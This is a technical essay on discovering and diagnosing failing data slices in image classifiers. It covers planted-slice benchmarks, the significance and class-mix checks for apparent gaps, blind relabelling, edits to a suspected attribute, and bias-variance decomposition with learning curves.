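*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces SpotCheck, a framework that generates simple pictures of coloured shapes. The model has to report whether a picture contains a square. To plant a failure, the researchers define a slice by a combination of features, such as pictures with both a square and a circle, and give every picture in it the wrong label in the training and validation sets. The test labels are correct, so a low test score on the slice means that the model has learned the wrong answer.

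The SpotCheck experimenters verified that the planted failures took hold in 100 configurations, each with one to three planted slices. The models were right on 99% of the pictures outside the slices and on almost none inside them. The experimenters knew every feature that varied between pictures, so they could also rule out other coherent failures. SpotCheck therefore combines the main advantage of trained models, that a real network makes the errors, with that of simulated models, a complete list of the failing slices. With that list, experimenters can also count false discoveries.

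SpotCheck sacrifices realism in both its images and the cause of its failures. It creates every failure by mislabelling all the training images in a slice, so it can't compare the three causes. Plumb and colleagues chose this method because it produced the failures they wanted most reliably. They leave open whether such failures differ from those that arise naturally.

SpotCheck can vary the number of slices and how narrowly each is defined. Plumb and colleagues counted a slice as found if a method's groups together covered at least 80% of it, using only groups at least 80% inside it. Their own method, PlaneSpot, found 88% of the slices, compared with 79% for Spotlight, 64% for Domino and 43% for Barlow. All four did worse when a model had more planted slices, often because they merged two slices into one group. All but Spotlight also did worse on slices defined by more features, which are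 rarer. Rarity therefore makes a slice harder to find even when rarity doesn't cause the model's failure.

An experimenter can also plant a correlation in the training set and leave the test set unchanged. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) used hand X-rays that a model had to sort into five stages of development. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from mid-puberty and to no others. For each of the three marks, the worst group their method found in the test set consisted of mid-puberty images, which lacked the mark the model had learned to associate with that stage.

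This correlation is as strong as it can be, because no training images conflict with it, whereas at α = 0.8 a tenth of them would. But Wang and colleagues tested only one of the two conflicting cells, the target without the attribute. To measure false alarms, they would also have had to put the mark on test images from the other four stages.

### Flaws that cause no failure

A flaw in the data doesn't always make a model fail. Plumb and colleagues repeated their experiment on photographs from COCO, a large public collection, where the task was to detect animals. They mislabelled groups such as "elephants with people" or "zebras". The model learned to fail on all the intended groups in only 65 of 90 configurations. A likely reason is that photographs of elephants without people kept their correct labels, and the network applied what it learned from them to all elephants.

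Some kinds of flaw were harder to plant than others. When Plumb and colleagues planted one slice per model, 54% of the successful ones were narrow groups such as "elephants with people". When they planted three, the share fell to 40%. A simple comparison of models with one and three slices would therefore have mixed the effect of the number of slices with the effect of how narrow they were. The researchers ran further experiments that varied one factor while holding the other constant.

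Eyuboglu and colleagues report counts of settings that weakly suggest something similar. Each cell gives the number of settings with trained models, then the number with simulated models.

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 / 197 | 520 / 520 | 287 / 394 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 / 55 | 176 / 352 | 30 / 55 |
| Brain-wave recordings | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |

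A simulated model can be made to fail on any dataset, while a trained one had to pass the 10-point test. If the researchers tried to train a model for every simulated setting, scarcity produced a large enough failure in only 15 of 55 chest X-ray datasets. That reading is uncertain because the paper doesn't explain the differences, and a ratio of exactly one half for the X-ray correlations looks more like a design choice than a result.

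The 520 out of 520 for photographs is also puzzling, because it would mean that every planted correlation, however weak, produced a gap of more than 10 points. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) checked the 886 settings they found in dcbench's public repository, many of which contain more than one planted slice. They found that the model did better on some slices than it did overall. By the benchmark's own definition, these slices should not count as failures, which gives reason to doubt the figure.

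Yu and colleagues don't break these cases down by type, but unequal classes could explain some of them. Suppose a tenth of the portraits show a necklace, and a model is right on half of those and on 95% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 90.5%. Portraits without a necklace but with the attribute that usually accompanies one might score 92%. The correlation has lowered their score below that of other portraits without a necklace, but it is still above the overall average. An experimenter who treats each conflicting cell as a separate slice would then have planted a real effect that doesn't count as a failure.

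### Which planted slices are easiest to find

Researchers have used planted slices mostly to test slice discovery methods. Such a method usually starts by using a neural network to turn each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar examples. It then looks for clusters with many errors and returns a few, ranking the members of each. The standard score is precision-at-10, the share of a cluster's ten top-ranked members that belong to the planted slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues give each planted slice the score of the returned cluster that matches it best. Their method, Domino, takes its embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, or from similar networks for medical data. It clusters the embeddings together with the labels and predictions, so that each cluster tends to contain one kind of error. Domino identified 36% of the 1,235 planted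 slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

The best search method depended on the cause. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's error-aware clustering reached an average precision-at-10 of 64%, about twice that of the next-best method. On correlation slices, a baseline without clustering beat it. The baseline sorts examples into the cells of the confusion matrix, the table of labels against predictions, and returns each cell as a group, such as the missed birds or the false alarms.

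Some arithmetic shows why this works. Suppose a model is right on 60% of a slice and 95% of everything else. In the correlation example with 10,000 photographs, it misses 400 of the 1,000 birds without sky and 200 of the 4,000 with sky, so two thirds of the missed birds belong to the slice. Now suppose the slice is nests, which make up 1.7% of the 5,000 birds, or 85 photographs. The model misses 34 nests and about 246 other birds, so only 12% of the missed birds are nests. Anyone looking for the nests has to separate them from the other errors by appearance, so a good embedding matters.

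When a method used the failing model's own internal representation instead of an outside network, precision-at-10 on photographs fell by nearly 15 points on average, but by much less on correlation slices. The medical images showed a similar pattern. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the sensible explanation that a model that relies on sky has to represent sky internally, so its representation separates photographs with sky from those without. A model that never learned to recognise nests need not group them together.

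They also report that rare slices were generally the hardest to find, with both simulated and trained models. In the simulated models, the accuracy gap is the same for all three types and the cause plays no part in the errors, so at least some of the difficulty must come from the data, most likely from the small number of examples. Weak slices of every type, with a low α, were also hard to find.

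Later studies disagree about the order. Yu and colleagues' method, MCSD, looks for a high-loss group whose members are close neighbours in the embedding. Wang and colleagues' method, InfEmbed, groups test examples whose predictions depend on the same training examples. The table gives precision-at-10 on trained models, as a percentage.

| Study | Data | Method | Rare | Correlation | Noisy-label |
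|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Photographs | MCSD | 61.1 | 47.4 | 60.6 |
| | | Domino | 52.5 | 36.2 | 51.7 |
| | | Spotlight | 28.7 | 32.3 | 43.2 |
| | | PlaneSpot | 18.1 | 26.1 | 29.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Photographs | InfEmbed | 65 | 55 | 67 |
| | | Domino | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| | Chest X-rays | InfEmbed | 57 | 62 | 73 |
| | | Domino | 39 | 60 | 58 |
| | Brain-wave recordings | InfEmbed | 64 | 65 | 81 |
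| | | Domino | 60 | 55 | 90 |

For MCSD, the best method in the study by Yu and colleagues, correlation slices are the hardest by more than 13 points. The same is true of Domino in their tests. But when Wang and colleagues ran Domino on photographs from the same benchmark, correlation slices were slightly easier for it than rare ones. Since the method is the same, the choice of slices is a likely cause of the difference.

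Yu and colleagues kept only the slice with the lowest accuracy in each setting, which removes groups that the model handled well and that a search for errors has little chance of finding. The public settings they used also include only 118 of the original 177 rare slices in photographs, compared with 248 of the 287 noisy-label slices and all 520 correlation slices. If the missing rare slices were harder than average, leaving them out would raise the score for rare slices. Keeping one slice per setting could also lower the score for correlation slices, because if a setting lists its two conflicting cells separately, a method gets no credit for finding the one that was dropped. Neither paper reports results with and without these choices, so it isn't possible to measure how much each contributes.

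The selection can't be the whole explanation. The method matters too, because Spotlight and PlaneSpot did worst on rare slices in the same settings where MCSD and Domino did worst on correlation slices. For example, when Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Spotlight, they required each group to contain at least 2% of the validation data, which is more than the whole hay slice contains.

In Yu and colleagues' data, the cause of failure is also confounded with the kind of photograph. All the correlation slices come from CelebA portraits, and all the rare and noisy-label slices come from ImageNet. A portrait with lipstick looks much like one without, while hay looks little like other food, so correlation slices might score lower simply because faces are harder to separate. Testing this would require planting all three flaws in the same groups of images from one collection.

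Noisy-label slices are never the hardest type in the table, and in seven of the ten rows they are the easiest. If the planted errors do reach the test labels, this makes sense, because the model's confident predictions repeatedly contradict the wrong labels within a single subclass. But the advantage is strongest at the top of the ranking. On average precision, which covers the whole ranking and not only the first ten examples, noisy-label slices were the hardest type for MCSD, at 38.4% compared with 40.3% for correlation slices and 52.4% for rare ones. At α = 0.3, 70% of a slice's members have correct labels, and little marks them as part of a failing group when the model classifies them correctly.

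The rankings of the methods are also open to some doubt, because PlaneSpot, Domino, InfEmbed and MCSD each came out ahead in the paper that introduced it. PlaneSpot did best on SpotCheck in its own paper, but worst of the four in the tests by Yu and colleagues. A method's designers know its strengths, and the benchmark, settings and metric they choose may favour it.

Some recent methods give up generality to target one cause of failure. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, 2023) searches only for correlation slices. It first trains a model under strong restrictions so that the model relies even more on the easy attribute. It then clusters the examples using that model's representation, which reflects this reliance. *FACTS* improved precision-at-10 by up to 35% over earlier methods.

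Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, planted a correlation slice and a rare slice in the same dataset. Each image shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and the model must give their sum. They coloured 90% of the images of two 1s red and removed some of the images of two 2s. The planted slices are therefore pairs of 1s that aren't red, and pairs of 2s. CB-SLICE requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named properties, such as "the left digit is 1" or "red", and then works out the answer from those predictions alone. The method groups the wrong answers by their predicted properties. Its precision-at-10 was 95% or 100%, depending on how they trained the model, compared with 41% to 44% for Domino on the same models.

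On three collections of photographs with known correlations, the method's scores ranged from 78% to 92%. It needs a list of properties that includes the one responsible for the failure, and labels for all of them, which few real datasets have. The published scores are averages over the planted slices, so they don't show whether the pairs of 1s were easier to find than the pairs of 2s.

The model's design makes it possible to distinguish two kinds of error, which ordinary clustering can't do. In some groups, the model gets a property wrong. In one unplanted group, for example, it mistook a 3 on the right for a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. In other groups, it gets every important property right but still gives the wrong answer. Konforti and colleagues attribute these errors to combinations that were too rare in training for the model to learn what they add up to.

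Their main example of such a rare combination is the pair of 1s that aren't red, which they had planted as a correlation slice. It is both, because colouring 90% of the pairs red created a misleading cue and left only a tenth of the pairs without it. The general correlation recipe has the same side effect. At α = 0.8 with even splits, only 10% of the birds appear without sky, and a stronger correlation leaves even fewer. To separate the two causes, an experimenter can keep the number of conflicting cases fixed and vary only the number of aligned ones. If the model gets worse on the conflicting cases as aligned ones are added, a shortage of conflicting examples can't explain the decline.

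## Telling the causes apart from a test set

A team that notices a weak slice in its own test set has to work back from the errors to the cause, unlike an experimenter who planted the flaw. The team can do much of this with five checks: whether the performance gap is more than chance, whether it remains when examples are compared within each class, whether the labels are right, whether the errors follow an attribute, and how common the slice was in training. The order matters because a chance gap or a batch of bad labels would distort the later checks.

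### Is the gap real?

Suppose the bird classifier is right on 78 of the 100 test photographs taken at dusk and on 92% of the others. The standard error of a share p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.1 points here. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the model's true accuracy at dusk is probably between 70% and 86%. The model is very likely worse at dusk, but the gap could be from 6 to 22 points, so the slice may or may not meet the 10-point threshold for a failure.

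That interval assumes the team picked dusk before looking at the results. More often, a person or an algorithm has looked through many slices and kept the worst. Suppose a search scores 200 slices of 50 photographs each, and the model's true accuracy is 92% on each slice. About three will still score 82% or lower by chance.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, put the problem in terms of hypothesis tests. If each test has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless slice, eight tests have a 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34% chance of flagging at least one. Their tool, Slice Finder, searches tables of data for slices such as "married" or "has a doctorate". It reports a slice only if the model's loss there is significantly higher than on the rest of the data and the effect size is also large enough:

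effect size = √2 × (loss in the slice − loss outside it) / √(variance in the slice + variance outside it).

An effect size of 1 means that the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. The effect size and the significance test are both necessary, because a trivial gap can be statistically significant in data on 30,000 people, and a handful of people can produce a huge gap by luck. In one experiment, Chung and colleagues skipped the significance test for simplicity, and one search method's top five slices included one with only five people and an effect size of 1.07.

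The significance test also has to allow for the number of slices searched. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by that number. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and aims to limit the share of reported slices that are false. Both work best when the team knows in advance how many slices it will test. Slice Finder instead uses alpha-investing, which starts with a budget for false alarms. Each test draws on the budget and each discovery adds to it. Slice Finder risks the whole budget on every test, starting with the broadest and largest slices. This works well if the real failures come early, but otherwise can leave little of the budget for later slices.

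These corrections reduce the number of false findings, but the gaps that survive still tend to look too large, because a search favours slices that had bad luck. Only fresh cases can fix that. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, built this step into an audit of a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They began with a fixed list of yes/no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question was long, and split the questions into two parts. On the first part, they compared the error rates of questions with and without each property. They then shuffled each property's yes/no values among the questions to create decoys, which can be related to the errors only by chance. If D of K decoys pass a threshold, and R of L real properties pass it, the estimated share of false findings is

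(L / K) × D / R.

If two of 100 decoys and ten of 41 real properties pass the threshold, the estimate is 0.41 × 2 / 10, or about 8%. Repantis and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that kept the estimate at or below 10%. They then reported a property only if the difference had the same direction on the second part of the questions and was at least 10 points.

In a purpose-built test, the model had to look up codes in linked tables. Its error rate was 65% on questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the others. The audit confirmed this pattern and five others, four of them variations on it. It confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks, although a standard slice search found groups there with error rates of up to 93%. A separate analysis of one benchmark shows why patterns need checking on fresh cases. Questions dense with names had an error rate 36 percentage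 points lower than other questions in the first part of the data, but only 5 points lower in the second.

The decoys themselves added little, since Benjamini–Hochberg at the same 10% setting, followed by the same check on held-out questions, selected exactly the same properties. When Repantis and colleagues removed all real patterns by shuffling the errors, the decoy method still reported something in 8.5% of runs in its worst setting, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered the 8.5% to about 4%, still well above the rate for Benjamini–Hochberg.

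The audit's failure to confirm a pattern is also weak evidence that none exists. In simulations with the same 115 to 160 questions, it confirmed a true 10-point gap less than 4% of the time, and its success rate reached 80% only when the gap was between 36 and 47 points. The simulated properties applied to half of the questions, so a rare slice would be even harder to confirm. A team with one suspected slice is in a better position because it can settle on a definition of "dusk", then collect a few hundred new dusk photographs and run a single test.

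### Comparing within each class

A slice can also score badly because it contains more of the class that the model classifies less accurately. Suppose a fifth of the photographs show birds, and the classifier is right on 80% of those and 96% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 92.8%. Any slice containing only typical birds will score 80% and meet the 10-point threshold, even though the model is as accurate on those birds as on others.

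In the chest X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 discovered groups, and the share of enlarged hearts ranged from 0.08 to 0.61. They formed the groups on one set of images and scored them on another, then applied a Bonferroni correction, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the significant gaps. The class mix is a much better one. Across the whole test set, the model caught 47% of enlarged hearts and correctly cleared 94% of the other images (its specificity). If those two rates were the same in every group, a group's accuracy would be

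0.47 × (share of enlarged hearts) + 0.94 × (share of other images).

This gives 0.90 for the group with the fewest enlarged hearts and 0.65 for the group with the most, so the class mix alone could have produced most of the observed range.

However, the two rates differed between groups, and comparing them changes which groups appear to be failing. The lowest-scoring group, in which the model called almost every image positive, had an accuracy close to the 0.65 expected from its class mix. A group associated with heavier men had an accuracy of 0.89, slightly above average, yet the model detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts in it. A third group, mostly women with medical devices visible on the X-ray, had an accuracy of 0.77. Its published rates imply that about a quarter of its members had an enlarged heart, which would give an expected accuracy of 0.82. The class mix therefore accounts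 for roughly half of that group's 10-point gap. The rest comes from false alarms, since specificity was only 0.83.

The same adjustment works for any measure that averages over cases. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) reweight the full test set to match the slice's class mix, then compare the two scores. If each class looks the same inside and outside the slice, and the model doesn't take slice membership as an input, the gap should disappear. A remaining gap means that the slice's birds look different from other birds, or that their labels mean something different.

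Even the separate rates for each class are reliable only if the labels are. Guidance on diagnostic tests from the US Food and Drug Administration includes an example in which a new test agrees with 91% of the positive results from an imperfect older test. If the number of healthy patients is quadrupled, agreement falls to 77%, although neither test has changed. The older test produces a few false positives, which make up a larger share of its positive results when more of the patients are healthy.

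### Blind relabelling

To check the labels, the team draws a random sample from the slice and another from the rest of the test set, mixes them, and gives them to experts to relabel. The experts should not see the old label, the model's prediction or which sample a case came from. They also need a written definition of each class, to avoid repeating the problem with the worn joints, where two sets of radiologists may have meant different things by "abnormal".

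The team compares the experts' labels with the old labels to get the slice's label-error rate, η, and with the model's predictions to get its true accuracy on the sample. Measuring accuracy this way is better than inferring it from the observed-accuracy formula, which assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors. If accuracy on the new labels rises to the level found outside the slice, bad test labels caused the low score. If the old labels are often wrong and the model repeats their errors, it probably learned them from training labels made in the same way. If η is no higher in the slice than outside it, the low score has another cause. Samples of 100 give only a rough answer, since 26 wrong labels out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of 18% to 35%.

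Rechecking only the cases where the model disagrees with the label saves money, but it can only raise the model's score, because nobody checks the cases where the model and the label agree on a wrong answer. In another of the FDA's examples, a new test catches 44 of 51 sick patients, a sensitivity of 86%. An imperfect older test disagrees with it on nine of the 220 patients, and a definitive test of those nine shows that the new test was right on eight. If the researchers correct the older test's results for only those nine patients, the new test's sensitivity appears to be 98%, because the recheck leaves out six other sick patients whom both tests missed.

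The bias is far larger when a model has learned the annotators' mistakes. In the earlier example of distant birds, the model was right on only 5% of the photographs but scored 90.5%. Rechecking only its apparent errors would raise the score to about 95%. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of methods for evaluating tests without a perfect reference, notes that researchers typically advise against this practice, known as discrepancy analysis, because it gives biased estimates.

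Wrong labels that match the model's prediction are common enough to matter in current benchmarks. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a test of whether models that read images report objects that aren't there. On one part of the test, the number of false reports almost doubled for most models, because many had been counted as correct under the wrong labels. On another part, the number fell. Rechecking the apparent errors alone would have found only reductions.

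A valid way to save money is to recheck all the apparent errors and a random quarter of the agreements, counting each rechecked agreement four times.

Hiding the model's answer from annotators also matters. In a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw a language model's suggested labels tended to adopt them. Scoring models against the resulting labels raised F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 for some labels. Those tasks were subjective, which leaves more room for influence, but *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a related problem in an objective task. Annotators who liked AI less were more accurate because they corrected more of the wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy made no meaningful difference, so they are not a substitute for hiding the suggestions.

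Experts will be unable to label some cases, and dropping those cases changes what the test measures. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) studied 51 people who judged 50 medical images with and without AI help. The help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% against the original labels, and from 78.4% to 80.8% against an independent radiologist's labels, a smaller and less consistent gain. The second comparison used only the 27 unambiguous images, so better labels and easier images both contributed to the change. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also set aside examples whose true label stayed unknown. When a diagnostic test gives unclear results, the FDA suggests calculating its performance twice, once counting those results as positive and once as negative. A team can treat undecided labels the same way and report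 both scores. If experts can't label many of the slice's cases but can label nearly all the cases outside it, the slice is probably hard for anyone.

A sample can also slightly understate the share of wrong labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reviewed the whole training set of a collection of scanned documents and found that 8.97% of the labels were wrong. An earlier estimate by the same researchers, based on a sample of 16,000 documents from the collection, was 8.1%. The difference is larger than sampling error. One possible reason is that some mistakes are visible only to someone who sees many examples together, such as when annotators sorted two similar kinds of document inconsistently.

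### Opposite errors and edited images

Once the team has checked the labels, it can test whether the model relies on an attribute. The team sorts the cases into the four combinations of target and attribute, then compares the rates of missed birds and false alarms in photographs with and without sky. If photographs without sky are harder, perhaps because they are darker, both kinds of error should be more common in them. If the model relies on sky as a sign of a bird, missed birds should be more common in photographs without sky, and false alarms less common.

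One group in the chest X-ray study fits this pattern. Bissoto and colleagues found many pacemakers in their second-worst group, and a model might well associate pacemakers with an enlarged heart. The model caught 77% of the enlarged hearts in the group, compared with 47% overall, but correctly cleared only 76% of the other images, compared with 94% overall. These errors are expected where a misleading attribute is present, but they would also appear in any cluster formed from high predicted scores, which the method partly used here. After Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on the group, its average accuracy across the two classes rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on the 200 test images with pacemaker records. With so few images, the gain could easily be chance.

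The stronger test is to change the attribute and keep everything else the same. The experiments with ink on moles and swapped markers on COVID-19 X-rays were tests of this kind. For the bird classifier, the team would add sky to the background of woodland photographs, with and without birds, and replace the sky in other photographs with trees. If the model relies on sky, adding it should turn missed birds into detections and create new false alarms, and removing it should do the reverse.

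An edit can also affect predictions by leaving visible seams, blurring the bird's outline or producing a picture unlike any in the training data. The team therefore needs control edits of the same size, such as replacing one patch of woodland with another. Suppose the model missed 30 woodland birds and detects 20 of them after the team adds sky, but only three after the control edit. About 17 of the 30 misses would then be due to the lack of sky. The team should also record the model's scores, because an edit can change a score substantially without changing the final prediction.

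### When nobody recorded the attribute

The four-way comparison requires a record of which photographs show sky. It can also mislead if the model relies on a second attribute that the team hasn't recorded. Bissoto and colleagues showed this by adding a bright line and a hospital tag to X-rays, each present in 80% of the training images with the disease and 20% of those without. They found a gap when they grouped the images by the line alone, but a much larger one when they grouped them by both the line and the tag.

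Experts relabelling a few hundred images can note the attributes at the same time. For larger sets, a second model can infer them. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict attributes such as age group or image quality from medical images. They used a small set of images with recorded attributes to correct the predicted probabilities, then grouped the remaining images by the corrected probabilities.

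An inferred attribute is least reliable for conflicting cases, which matter most, because they are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 birds appear without sky, and a sky detector is right 90% of the time. It marks 90 of those 100 birds as "no sky", along with 90 of the 900 that do have sky, so half of the "no sky" group actually has sky. If the classifier misses 60% of birds without sky and 5% of those with it, the measured miss rate in the "no sky" group is 32.5% instead of 60%. A detector trained on the same skewed photographs may be even worse, because it may have learned to infer sky from the presence of a bird.

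Sometimes the team doesn't know which attribute to suspect and can see only the model's outputs. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make pictures from a written description, then scored them with the classifier. Language models revised the description to raise the score for one class, and the cycle repeated, producing a list of words that the classifier associates with that class. The paper tested the method on datasets with known misleading attributes, including Waterbirds, where water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. If "sky" appeared in the list for "bird", the team could test that attribute next, but it still wouldn't know how many errors sky caused in real photographs. The generator might also have drawn sky behind every bird even when the description didn't mention it.

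### Estimating how common the slice was in training

If the labels are sound and no attribute explains the errors, scarcity is the most likely cause. The test set can be used to estimate how common the slice was in the training data. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen test photographs show nests, the share is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. A training set of 10,000 would then contain about 130 to 310 photographs of nests.

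A subgroup's share of the test set is a fair estimate of its share of the training set only if someone split a single collection at random into the two, as Eyuboglu and colleagues assume throughout. Many test sets don't meet this condition. Medical researchers often add patients with a rare disease, benchmark designers even out the classes or keep only hard questions, and teams that suspect a weakness collect more examples of it. The test set may also come from another hospital, or the developers may have shown the model some training images more often than others. A model that was first trained on a large outside collection may have seen thousands of examples of the subgroup there.

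Metal hardware in bone X-rays was uncommon but easily detected, so a slice's low share of the data doesn't prove that scarcity caused the model to fail on it. If the model does well on most other slices of about the same size, the suspected slice probably has a problem besides scarcity.

### Three slices with the same score

Suppose a classifier scores 70% on each of three slices of 200 photographs, with 60 apparent errors per slice, and 92% elsewhere. The interval for each slice runs from about 63% to 76%, so all three gaps are almost certainly larger than 10 points. The class mix can't explain the gaps, because outside the slices the classifier does equally well on photographs with and without birds.

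The first slice consists of harbour photographs. When experts relabel all 200 of them, the results are as follows.

| | Original label right | Original label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 136 | 48 | 184 |
| Model wrong | 12 | 4 | 16 |

The original labels were wrong on 52 photographs, so η is 0.26. The model's answer matched the label on 136 + 4 = 140 photographs, which gives the score of 70%. But it was right on 184, or 92%. The model does as well on harbours as on everything else, and the team needs to correct its test set.

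The second slice contains 100 photographs of birds without sky and 100 of empty sky. The model misses 30 of the birds and raises 30 false alarms on the empty sky. The third slice contains 200 photographs of birds in nests, and the model misses 60 of them. Relabelling doesn't change the model's score on either slice.

The second and third slices are easy to tell apart here only because the second includes both kinds of conflicting case. If the search had instead returned 200 woodland birds, of which the model missed 60, that slice would look just like the nests. Both slices would contain only birds, with good labels and the same number of misses. Both could also be rare in training, since a strong correlation between birds and sky leaves few birds without sky, and nests often have no sky behind them either. Photographs of empty sky, which would be in neither slice, can separate the two causes.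 A model that relies on sky will raise more false alarms on them than on other photographs without birds, while a model that has merely seen too few nests won't.

| Check | Harbours | Birds without sky and empty sky | Nests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on original labels | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Score on experts' labels | 92% | 70% | 70% |
| False alarms on empty sky | 8% | 30% | 8% |
| False alarms on other photographs without birds | 8% | 8% | 8% |
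| Effect of adding sky to missed birds | Little | Model detects many of them | Little |
| Share of training data | Any | Often small | Small |

A model can still rely on sky to recognise birds even if its rate of false alarms on empty sky is normal. If it predicts "bird" only when it detects both sky and the outline of a bird, it will miss woodland birds without raising false alarms on empty sky. Adding sky to the images of missed birds would reveal this kind of reliance, so the team should run both checks before attributing the misses to scarcity.

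### What no test set can reveal

Even after a full set of checks on the nests, two explanations remain. The model may have seen too few nests, or birds in nests may be so well hidden that more examples would hardly help. In either case, the model would miss birds despite good labels and show no sign of a shortcut. Pfohl and colleagues point out that their weighted comparisons, a form of statistical adjustment, can't always separate errors caused by under-representation from differences that would remain with the best possible model. To tell the two apart, the team has to vary the number of training examples and plot the resulting accuracy as a learning curve.

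A test set with good labels also can't show whether the training labels were good. If annotators marked distant birds as "no bird" in the training set, and a more careful group labelled the test set, the model will miss distant birds whose test labels are correct. That slice could look like the nests on every check described here.

Some failures don't show up in the results because the test set lacks the cases that would expose them. If every bird in the test set has sky behind it, the team can't measure how often the model misses birds against other backgrounds. Testing at a second hospital doesn't always supply the missing cases, as shoulder position in the COVID-19 X-rays showed. The FDA similarly warns that studies including only very healthy and very sick patients make a diagnostic test look better than it will be on the people in between.

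Finally, a team can test only the explanations it has thought of or recorded. Bissoto and colleagues had about 20 recorded attributes for each X-ray, unusually many for a public collection. They still could not explain why the model caught 39% of enlarged hearts in one group and 15% in another with a similar profile. They also could not explain their worst group, where the model's scores remained too high after they had accounted for every recorded attribute.

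## What the training data and retraining add to the diagnosis

A team that can retrain its model can test whether it misses nests because it had too few examples or because the birds are well hidden, by changing the number of nests in the training data and measuring the error each time. The team can also check the training data for wrong labels, which a carefully labelled test set can't reveal.

### Bias, variance and noise

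Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divided a group's error into three parts that call for different remedies. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training one model on each. For any photograph, the main prediction is the answer that most of these models give. The optimal prediction is the answer most likely to match the label, given everything visible in the photograph. Bias is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one and 0 otherwise. Variance is the share of models that disagree with the main prediction. Noise is the chance that the label differs from the optimal prediction. Then

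group error = noise + bias + variance,

where each term is a weighted average over the group.

The weights are necessary because disagreement between models sometimes reduces the error. Suppose ten models classify a clear, correctly labelled photograph of a bird in a nest. If eight of them answer "bird", the bias is 0, the variance is 0.2 and the error is 20%. If only three do, the main prediction is "no bird", so the bias is 1 and the variance is 0.3. The error is then 70%, the bias minus the variance, because the three models that disagree with the majority are right. Variance therefore counts as negative wherever the main prediction is wrong. The noise term has a similar weight, since with two classes a wrong label matches a wrong prediction.

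More data usually reduces variance, so fewer retrained models differ from the majority prediction. This lowers the error where that prediction is right, but raises it where the prediction is wrong and stays wrong. Adding more photographs in the same proportions can therefore make a failing slice worse.

Rarity shows up mainly as variance. If a training set has few nests, a model relies on coincidences that depend on which nests were sampled, so models trained on different samples disagree. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more examples when a group's variance is high. But if nests are so rare that hardly any model learns them, the models will agree on "no bird", and the shortage will appear as bias instead.

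Noise only partly reflects label error. If annotators flip 10% of the labels on clear photographs at random, the noise is 10%. But noise also comes from photographs in which nobody could make out the bird, and Chen and colleagues attribute it mainly to information missing from the data. They leave historical bias in labels out of their analysis. Consistent label errors produce little noise. If annotators mark 95% of distant birds as "no bird", the label is easy to predict, and the noise is only 5%. If the team then corrects the labels and scores the old models again, the same mistake appears as bias, because nearly all the models give the same wrong answer.

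### Why correlation doesn't map to bias

Correlation slices can fall under any of the three terms, not just the remaining one, bias. In the earlier example, the sky predicted the label better than the bird's outline did, so following the sky was optimal, and the errors on conflicting cases would count as noise even though every label was right. If the bird is easy to see but networks use the sky anyway because it is simpler, nearly all of them make the same mistake, which is bias. If the training set has only a few woodland birds, and the model learns to recognise them from some samples but not others, the errors are partly variance.

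The definition of the group is also a problem. Chen and colleagues compare groups such as men and women, whose membership is known before the correct label. But a case belongs to a correlation slice only if its attribute disagrees with its label, so knowing its membership can reveal the label. For example, someone who sees sky in a photograph and is told that it is a conflicting case can infer that it shows no bird. The optimal prediction and the split between bias and noise therefore depend on whether the model may use group membership.

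### Learning curves for a single group

A team can estimate variance by retraining on different samples and counting how often the resulting models disagree. Separating bias from noise is much harder, because both produce errors that remain however much data the team collects. Chen and colleagues note that no estimate of noise is guaranteed to approach the true value without further assumptions about the data. But noise cancels out when a team compares two models on the same data, so the team can still learn which has less bias.

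A learning curve avoids part of the problem by treating everything that more data can't remove as a single floor. Chen and colleagues assume that, once a group has enough training examples, its error follows

error = k × n^(−b) + d,

where n is the number of training examples from the group, k and b describe how fast the error falls, and d is the floor. The floor combines noise with whatever bias remains after unlimited training data.

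A group with k = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 0.03 has an error of 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 with 100 examples and 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04 with 10,000. A million examples would lower it only to 0.031. A second group with k = 0.1, b = 0.5 and d = 0.12 also has an error of 0.13 with 100 examples, but its error is still 0.121 with 10,000. The two groups look the same on a test set at 100 examples, but collecting more data helps only the first substantially.

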